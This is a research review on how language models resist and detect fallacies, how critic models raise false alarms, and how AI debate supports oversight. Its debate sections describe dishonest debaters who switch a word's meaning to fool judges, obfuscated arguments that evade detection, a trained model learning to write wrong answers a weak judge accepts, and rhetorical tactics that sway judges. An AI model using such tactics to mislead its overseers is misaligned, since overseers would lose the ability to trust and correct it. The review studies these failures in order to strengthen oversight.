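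2. The model sees the false claim without any argument, such as "The element most abundant in the Earth's crust is not Oxygen." If it accepts the claim, the trial ends, because it gave way without a fallacy.
3. The model reads up to three rounds of argument for the claim, all based on the same fallacy. It answers the original question again after each round, and the trial ends if it switches to the wrong answer.

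A case is valid if the model passes the first two steps. The resistance score after round k is

valid cases in which the model has not given the wrong answer after round k ÷ all valid cases

Under this formula, a model that becomes unsure still counts as having resisted. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions, and 60 of those cases remain valid after the bare claim. After three rounds, it gives 12 correct answers, 6 unsure ones and 42 wrong ones. Its score is 18/60, or 30%, although it kept the correct answer in only 20% of valid cases.

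The table gives the scores after three rounds, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Model | Equivocation | All ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20.3% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 29.4% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.6% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.8% | 89% |

Llama-3.1-405B switched to the wrong answer in about 71% of valid cases when the argument used equivocation, while DeepSeek-V3 did so in 13%. Shen and colleagues conclude that resistance consistently improves with model size. This is true of the Llama models' average scores but not of their scores on equivocation, where the 70B model did worse than the 8B model. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current models would do.

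Equivocation may not be the only reason the models gave way, because the arguments could also contain invented evidence. For the question about the Earth's crust, a model made up a "Granite Analysis Project" that supposedly found that the crust was 55.4% silicon. The models that wrote the arguments received such inventions along with true facts from Wikipedia. The second step of the trial shows that a model can resist a bare false claim, but not that it can resist the same claim supported by fake evidence. Adding an argument with the same fake evidence but no fallacy would separate the two effects.

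Fake evidence probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The writers had the same material for all ten fallacies, yet Llama-3.1-405B resisted equivocation far less often than most of the other fallacies. The switch in a word's meaning may have made the difference, or the writers may have used the material differently for each fallacy.

The sample equivocation also differs from an order error in a report because its change of meaning is explicit. It argues that oxygen isn't truly abundant because it is bound up in rocks and water, and includes the instruction to "Redefine 'abundance' as structural necessity". A report that moves from slower growth to a smaller total usually contains no such warning, so the error may be harder to catch. Forecasts also have no right answer for a model to remember, whereas a model can reject the oxygen argument from memory without noticing the flaw in the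 reasoning.

### Models that mark graphs

Marking students' work is closer to a critic's job, because the model has to compare an answer with what the question requires. In their November 2026 stress test, Zammel and colleagues had models mark artificially altered graphs of a car's motion. Two of the exercises are the pair described earlier, in which a car goes forward, stops and goes backward. In another, the car speeds up from rest and then keeps a constant speed. The table describes four of the cases.

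| Graph submitted | Marker | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity flattens and then falls, but stays above zero | GPT-6 Astra | 3 out of 10, all for going forward |
| Position rises to a narrow peak and then falls | GPT-6 Astra | 6 out of 10, none for stopping |
| Position stays level, then falls more and more steeply | GPT-6 Astra | 0 out of 3 for speeding up |
| Velocity is in broken, branching pieces with no clear zero line | GPT-5.1 | 10 out of 10 |

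The first three decisions are correct and require the marker to separate levels from rates. On the first graph, someone who confused height with slope would think the car stopped where the line was flat and reversed where it fell. GPT-6 Astra wrote that a flat line above zero means steady forward motion, and that a falling one doesn't mean the car is going backward. On the second graph, it distinguished a momentary turning point from a stop that lasts. On the third, it noted that the slope was changing in the wrong direction.

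GPT-5.1's full marks for the broken graph are much harder to defend. It explained that the car had stopped because the flat part of the line lay at zero velocity. But a flat line shows only that velocity is constant, and the graph had no clear zero line, so GPT-5.1 had assumed that the constant velocity was zero. A critic that did this with prose would approve an argument that lacks a premise its conclusion needs.

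These cases don't show that GPT-6 Astra is the better marker. The two models saw different images and had different instructions, and Zammel and colleagues selected cases to discuss instead of measuring an error rate. GPT-5.1 also didn't give every distorted graph full marks. It gave 300 altered versions of the velocity exercise an average of 8.16 out of 10, and at least 16 of them got less than 6.

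Zammel and colleagues also discussed the broken graph informally with GPT-6 Astra, which acted as a critic of GPT-5.1's marking. It flagged the unclear zero line but didn't mention the broken and branching lines until the researchers pointed them out. A second model reviewing the first may therefore miss an obvious fault.

### Critics that invent faults

Critics are models asked to find faults in a text or in another model's answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The researchers also found signs that models could recognise some flaws without stating them, so a critic reporting no flaws is weak evidence that a text is sound.

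OpenAI's next major study of critics, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), dealt with computer code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. Neither study tested for order errors. Reviewers can often run a program to check whether a bug is real, but they can't do that with an ambiguous sentence.

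More recent work on fallacies also found that models report faults that aren't there. In *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025), models without extended reasoning, such as Grok-2 and DeepSeek V3, were often better than reasoning models at detecting whether a fallacy was present, probably because the reasoning models read too much into sound statements. The reasoning models tended to be better at naming the type of fallacy.

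Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, explain why ordinary tests can underestimate false alarms. The LOGIC dataset contains no sound arguments, so it can't measure false alarms. Other datasets have a class for texts without a fallacy, but it mostly contains loose opinions, remarks and arguments that don't resemble any of the fallacies. Of 183 such texts from four datasets, only three were sound arguments structured like a fallacy.

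Citing a climate scientist about the climate, for example, is sound, while citing a talk-show host about it is an appeal to false authority. The two arguments have the same form, so a detector that objects whenever someone cites an authority will flag the sound argument along with the fallacious one.

Singh and colleagues had a model write hundreds of sound arguments of this kind. Three people checked a sample of 72 and, in the final count, judged 67 to be sound. The table shows how often detectors wrongly reported a fallacy when they had to choose one of eight types or "none".

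| Detector | Ordinary texts without a fallacy | Sound arguments built like a fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| ModernBERT, trained on the dataset | 16.6% | 58.9% |

The language models had to answer without reasoning step by step, so these may not be the best results they could achieve. Equivocation was not among the eight fallacies. But it is easy to write sound arguments that look like order errors:

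- Growth fell from 40% to 30% this year, so the firm has fewer customers than a year ago.
- Growth fell from 40% to −5% this year, so the firm has fewer customers than a year ago.

The first argument is wrong and the second is right, but a critic that has learned to object whenever a writer infers a smaller total from falling growth will flag both. That critic would still get a perfect score on a test that included only the first argument.

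### How many flags are right

False alarms matter because most sentences in a report are sound. If 20 of 1,000 sentences confuse a level with a rate of change, a critic that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones will flag 18 errors and 49 sound sentences.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an order error | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound sentences | 49 | 931 | 980 |
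| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are right, or 27%. "The critic catches 90% of errors" and "73% of its flags are wrong" are both true. In general, if e is the share of sentences with an error, c the share of errors caught and f the share of sound sentences wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are right is

ec ÷ [ec + (1 − e)f]

If 2% of sentences contain an error, even a critic that caught every error would be right in only 29% of its flags if it also flagged 5% of the sound sentences. Reducing false alarms improves that share much more than catching more errors does.

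| Sound sentences wrongly flagged | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 18 | 65% |
| 5% | 49 | 18 | 27% |
| 24.1% | 236 | 18 | 7% |
| 37.6% | 368 | 18 | 5% |

The last two rows use Claude Sonnet 5's false alarm rates from Singh and colleagues. These rows are only illustrations, since the rates are for other fallacies and for short arguments rather than sentences in a report. But the rates suggest that the assumed 5% may be too low for a critic asked to look for fallacies in general.

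A critic whose flags are right 27% of the time can still be useful to an editor, who would find 18 of the 20 errors by reading 67 sentences instead of 1,000. But if a program rewrote every flagged sentence, it would change 49 sound sentences to fix 18 faulty ones.

A second critic could help by checking the flags. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 16 correct flags and 2 or 3 false ones would remain, so 87% of the remaining flags would be correct. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because models often share mistakes. If both critics object whenever a text infers a smaller total from falling growth, the second will confirm the first one's false alarms.

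### A general request or a specific question

A critic's false alarms also depend on which sentences it has to judge. The simplest prompt is "Find any faults in this text." A more specific prompt would have the critic label each claim as about a level, a rate or a change in the rate. Where a claim of one kind supports a claim of another, the critic would then identify the extra fact the inference needs and report whether the text gives it.

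The specific request should help because it narrows the search. Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 sentences move from one order to another, and those 200 include all 20 errors. If the critic checks only those 200 with the same accuracy as before, it makes 18 correct flags and 9 false ones, so 67% of its flags are correct instead of 27%.

But the 180 sound sentences in that group most resemble errors. If the critic wrongly flagged 37.6% of them, it would raise 68 false flags, and only 21% of its flags would be right. The critic could also misclassify a claim at the first stage and never check it. The specific request is therefore better only if the critic judges the bridging premise correctly and doesn't object to every change of order.

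No one seems to have published a comparison of these two requests. The closest evidence, from studies of other fallacies and of graphs, is mixed.

Papadopulos and colleagues found that listing typical patterns for each fallacy, rather than only naming the fallacies, raised accuracy on LOGIC by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. This suggests that telling a model what to look for helps. But every argument in LOGIC contains a fallacy, so the test couldn't show whether the patterns also caused more false alarms.

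In Singh and colleagues' study, false alarms depended on how the question was asked. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to choose a type of fallacy or "none", it flagged sound arguments structured like a fallacy 13.5 percentage points more often than ordinary texts. When it only had to say whether there was a fallacy, it flagged them 7.7 points less often than ordinary texts. Having to name a type may have encouraged it to match arguments to fallacies by their form. A critic asked specifically about order errors might likewise flag them where there are none.

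Asking a model to reason before it answers may also help. In LoFa, Shen and colleagues found that instructions to reason step by step raised GPT-4's resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points on one set of questions, though its resistance to appeals to authority fell by about 2 points. This again tested whether the model gave way, not whether it could find the fault.

Zammel and colleagues' cases give mixed evidence on whether specific prompts help AI critics. GPT-6 Astra discussed the broken lines only after a specific prompt. But GPT-5.1 gave the broken graph full marks even though it had a hint to look at the plotted value of velocity. The hint didn't make it check whether the graph showed that value clearly.

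A fair comparison would give both requests the same faulty texts and the same similar texts with sound reasoning. One faulty text could be the hospital paragraph from the previous section, which infers "fewer patients waiting" from slower growth in the waiting list. In the sound version, the list would shrink by 100 in 2025 and the conclusion would stay the same. A useful critic must object only to the faulty version.

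An editor would still need the general request, because the specific one would miss other faults, such as the false premise in Krugman's forecast about the internet. The editor could make each request in its own conversation and count its false alarms separately, so that many general complaints don't hide a few correct flags about levels and rates.

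## Debate and cross-examination

In a debate, one model criticizes a text, another defends it, and a judge decides between them. The defender can answer false alarms, which go unanswered when a critic works alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

### How a weaker judge could reach the right answer

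In a debate, two models see the same question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards that model. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

Their example of counting primes shows how the judge can know much less than the debaters. Suppose a model called Alice says there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all. But Alice also has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to 80,000, so at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and so on. After about 20 splits only one number is left, so the judge only has to check Alice's addition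 and whether that number is prime. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no wrong count to pick.

With perfect debaters and a fast program as the judge, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes.

The method works only if Bob knows which half is wrong and words keep the same meaning from one round to the next. Experiments with people had problems with each of these conditions.

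### Choosing a meaning after the challenge

*Writeup*, a 2020 post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that they ran at OpenAI. One side argued honestly for the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other argued for a wrong one. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

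Early free-text debates didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest side dodged questions and steered attention elsewhere. Barnes and colleagues then had the debaters focus on one disputed claim per round, but the dishonest side could still leave a term ambiguous and choose its meaning after hearing the objection.

Suppose the dishonest side argues that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It says that three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. Each of those counts is correct only if its range includes 5.

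| Where 5 counts | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | Flaw in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both ranges | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | The total counts 5 twice |
| Only in the lower range | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | There is one prime between 5 and 10, not two |
| Only in the upper range | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | There are two primes between 0 and 5, not three |

The argument fails on every reading, but the dishonest side can switch between readings. It counts 5 in whichever range the opponent challenges, lower or upper, so a judge who looks only at that range sees a true claim each time.

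Equivocation about growth works the same way. In the hospital example, "the backlog is easing" could mean that the backlog is growing more slowly or that it is shrinking.

An opponent could ask what "between" means, but this is harder when an argument contains many unfamiliar terms and each side has only 250 characters. The judge also cannot rule against anyone who speaks ambiguously, because the honest side will do so too.

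### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Barnes and colleagues' remedy is cross-examination, which works like this:

1. A debater makes an argument, and the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Before deciding which part to attack, the opponent asks the copy what a term means. The copy doesn't know what has happened in the debate since.
3. The copy answers. The opponent may ask around ten times, out of the judge's sight, and choose which answer to quote.
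4. If the answers agree, the opponent attacks the part of the argument that fails under that meaning and quotes the answer as proof of what the debater meant.
5. If the answers conflict, the opponent shows the judge the inconsistency.

In Barnes and colleagues' example about primes, the dishonest side answered that "between 5 and 10" meant above 5 and up to 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest side attacked the claim that there were two. If the answer had put 5 in both ranges, the honest side would have attacked the addition for counting 5 twice.

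Saving a copy is easy with a language model, because the same model can read the transcript up to the chosen point and no further. For people, Barnes and colleagues suggested replaying the debate from an earlier round, or questioning a teammate who had left the room.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In practice, Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several examples, but they don't report how often judges were right with and without it. (*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a theory paper from 2026, uses "cross-examination" for a different rule, under which an opponent accepts or disputes a stated probability at each step.)

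In the theory, each debater should be able to predict the other's answers because both are copies of the same model. Readers objected in the comments on the post that copies defending different sides may spend their effort on different things. They also objected to the version with human teammates, in which a team wins if it can tell which answer came from the absent teammate, because a losing team could demand this test and win half the time by guessing. One reader proposed yes-or-no questions instead, with the questioned team losing if its members disagreed, but recognised that members of an honest team could disagree on an obscure question.

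A further objection to debate in general is that some questions, such as whether viruses are alive, may have no right answer because their terms are vague. "Is AI progress slowing?" can be one of these questions. Debate training could also produce models that are good at convincing people, whether or not they are right.

### A debate about slowing progress

Suppose two models debate whether AI systems will stay weak. They use an invented ability score, on which anything above 240 counts as strong.

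| End of year | Score (level) | Yearly gain (rate) | Change in the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70 | | |
| 2023 | 100 | 30 | |
| 2024 | 160 | 60 | +30 |
| 2025 | 210 | 50 | −10 |

The forecaster opens with "Progress is slowing, so these systems will stay weak." Without cross-examination, it can defend each half of the claim separately. If the challenger objects that the systems are still improving, the forecaster can reply that it meant the yearly gain, which did fall. If the challenger objects that smaller gains still add up, the forecaster can reply that systems that have stopped advancing can't become strong. Both replies sound reasonable, but they use "progress" in different senses.

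In cross-examination, the challenger first questions a copy of the forecaster saved just after the opening statement. The challenger can ask whether "progress" means how capable the systems are, how much they improve in a year, or how quickly that yearly improvement is changing.

| "Progress" means | "Progress is slowing" then means | Do the figures support it? | Does "will stay weak" follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
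| The level | Ability has stalled | No, the score rose from 160 to 210 | Yes, if the stall lasts |
| The rate | The yearly gain has shrunk | Yes, from 60 to 50 | No |
| The change in the rate | The yearly gain is no longer rising as it did | Yes, the change went from +30 to −10 | No |

The copy can't pick the safest meaning because it doesn't know which half of the sentence the challenger will attack. Suppose it answers that "progress" means the yearly gain. The challenger quotes this answer, agrees that the gain has shrunk, and disputes only the inference that follows "so". If the gain shrinks by another 10, to 40, the score will still reach 250 at the end of 2026. The judge only has to decide whether 210 plus 40 is more than 240.

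The forecaster can still defend its conclusion by adding the premise that all future gains will total no more than 30 points. This is a much stronger claim than saying progress is slowing, and it needs its own evidence.

In a second run of the debate, the forecaster is honest and believes that premise because it expects developers to run out of training data. It opens with the same sentence but has never settled on what "progress" means. When asked, its copies usually say they mean the yearly gain, but one time in ten they say they mean how able the systems are. A challenger who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one such answer, which it can show the judge alongside the others. The judge then sees a contradiction and may conclude that the honest forecaster is lying.

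Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce this danger. The rules could also let the forecaster restate its argument once. It might reply that it expects gains of 15 points next year, 5 the year after and almost nothing from then on, so the score will level off at about 230. The two sides can then argue about training data, their actual disagreement. A dishonest forecaster could restate its argument too, but it would have to defend the same steep drop in yearly gains.

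*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) goes further in this direction by having the two sides look for the specific point that causes their disagreement and letting either adopt the other's answer. This suits an honest but vague speaker better than a contest does, but it depends on both sides trying to find the right answer.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination helps an opponent who can find the flaw in an argument once its terms are clear. Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the flaw. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

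Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. The dishonest side claims that it has no prime factor below some size and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one, round after round, could factor the number. The opponent can honestly reply only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater could give the same reply to a long, sound argument, so the judge can't tell the two cases apart.

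The problem also arose with the physics puzzles. Two honest arguments ran to around 30 claims each before they were half complete, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side. If a conclusion needs 30 independent claims to all be true, it has a 74% chance of holding when each claim is 99% likely, but only a 29% chance when each is 96% likely.

Confusion between a level and a rate is fairly easy to locate in a single sentence. But in a forecast with hundreds of linked assumptions, an opponent might be sure that the final total is far too high and still not find the step that treated a yearly figure as a total.

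### Prover-estimator debate and its blind spot

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. Alice, the prover, splits her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim, and a person judges only the last claim they reach.

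Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice scores well only if she can pick a claim Bob is badly wrong about and say whether his probability is too high or too low. She can't find one, so she gains very little by hiding the flaw.

An honest prover can win only if it can answer every claim in the argument and the argument is stable, meaning that slight doubts about the claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of the studies on it. The chance that the majority verdict is wrong is at most four times the chance that any one study is wrong, so a 2% doubt about each study becomes at most an 8% doubt about the verdict. But if a conclusion depends on 30 claims all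 being true, a 2% doubt about each can become a 60% doubt about the conclusion.

Many long forecasts are chains of this kind. If a correct argument has no stable version, an honest prover may still lose. This makes the method less useful but no less safe, since a false argument still can't win on average. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability wrongly, and the July 2026 version corrects this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) handles the same class of stable problems with simpler rules and a stronger guarantee.

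Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, used prover-estimator debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The case depends on four claims: that training has taught the system to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving correct answers in most cases, that this stays true once the system is in use, and that its remaining mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm. They don't think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind, which would require, among other things, a guarantee that the system doesn't avoid winning strategies during training, and human judges without large systematic errors.

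Buhl and colleagues list equivocation as one weakness, because a debater might define a term differently in different claims, and people who judge only single claims at the end might not notice. They write that cross-examination avoids this failure but prover-estimator debate does not, and they hope future methods will combine the two.

In the forecast about AI, for example, Alice could split the argument into two claims, "progress is slowing" and "if progress is slowing, these systems will stay weak". Someone who judges only the first claim may accept it because they take "slowing" to mean smaller yearly gains, while someone who judges only the second may accept it because they take "slowing" to mean that ability has stalled. If Bob correctly predicts both verdicts, he gives both claims a high probability, and the bad argument survives. The method that handles long arguments best therefore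 lacks the most important protection against order errors.

### Experiments with debate in 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have tested debate on confusion between levels and rates of change, or on forecasts of any kind. Recent experiments use questions with known answers, and their results depend heavily on who judges the debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate.

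| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. People who instead questioned a single adviser assigned to defend one of the statements did not improve (51% before, 49% after).

The gain for people is less impressive than it looks. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic, and the group that read debates began below 50% accuracy. Guessing again would have brought that group to about 50%. Judging from the percentages, there were about 90 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is clearly better than guessing.

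Carro and colleagues also required each debater to keep to one line of argument throughout, to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous language. Their experiment therefore didn't test whether a judge would notice a debater changing what "growth" means.

Experiments on code, logic and mathematics come closer to quantitative analysis. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution and a critic agree or disagree with it, while a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the proposer in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points instead of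 just summarising them.

A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. So for an order error that is visible in the text, a critic may do as well as a full debate. Extra rounds should matter more when a speaker can change a word's meaning under challenge, which is a much smaller risk with a computer program or a logic puzzle.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when training used the true answers. The critic helped more later in training, when accuracy held up with it but declined without it as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

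This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words solved this, though the objections lost some nuance. A critic can still ask within that limit whether a speaker means a level or a rate of change.

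*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) includes debates on 100 arithmetic word problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. Such problems can involve rates and totals, but they normally make clear what each number measures, so they test a judge's ability to follow a calculation more than its ability to spot a word with two meanings.

### A judge who shares the confusion

All these methods rely on the judge to recognise a good objection. More than a third of people in a British survey thought that falling inflation meant falling prices. A judge with the same confusion might accept that slower progress means weaker systems and dismiss the challenger's correct reply as a quibble. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by judges to average out over training, but not mistakes that judges share. If judges share this confusion, training would reward debaters for exploiting it.

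More judges help only if most of them understand the point. If three judges each have a 36% chance of misreading a claim, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, and this rises to 65% if each has a 60% chance. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, majority votes among people were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, but the questions didn't depend on a word that most people misunderstand.

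Rhetorical tactics can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most debates, one side used padding, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits the weight people give to what they hear first. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right.

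Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt at manipulation would probably have less effect. The estimated effect of fallacies alone was 7.1 points, which could be due to chance, and equivocation wasn't among the seven fallacies they used. AI judges may be no safer, since equivocation often swayed several older models in the LoFa tests.

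Cross-examination could help a judge who confuses levels with rates of change by having them do a calculation instead of interpreting a disputed word. A judge who thinks slower progress means weaker systems can still add a yearly gain of 40 to a score of 210, especially if a claim record labels which number is which. This would only work if the judge accepted that the sum settles the argument, and nobody has tested whether confused judges would.
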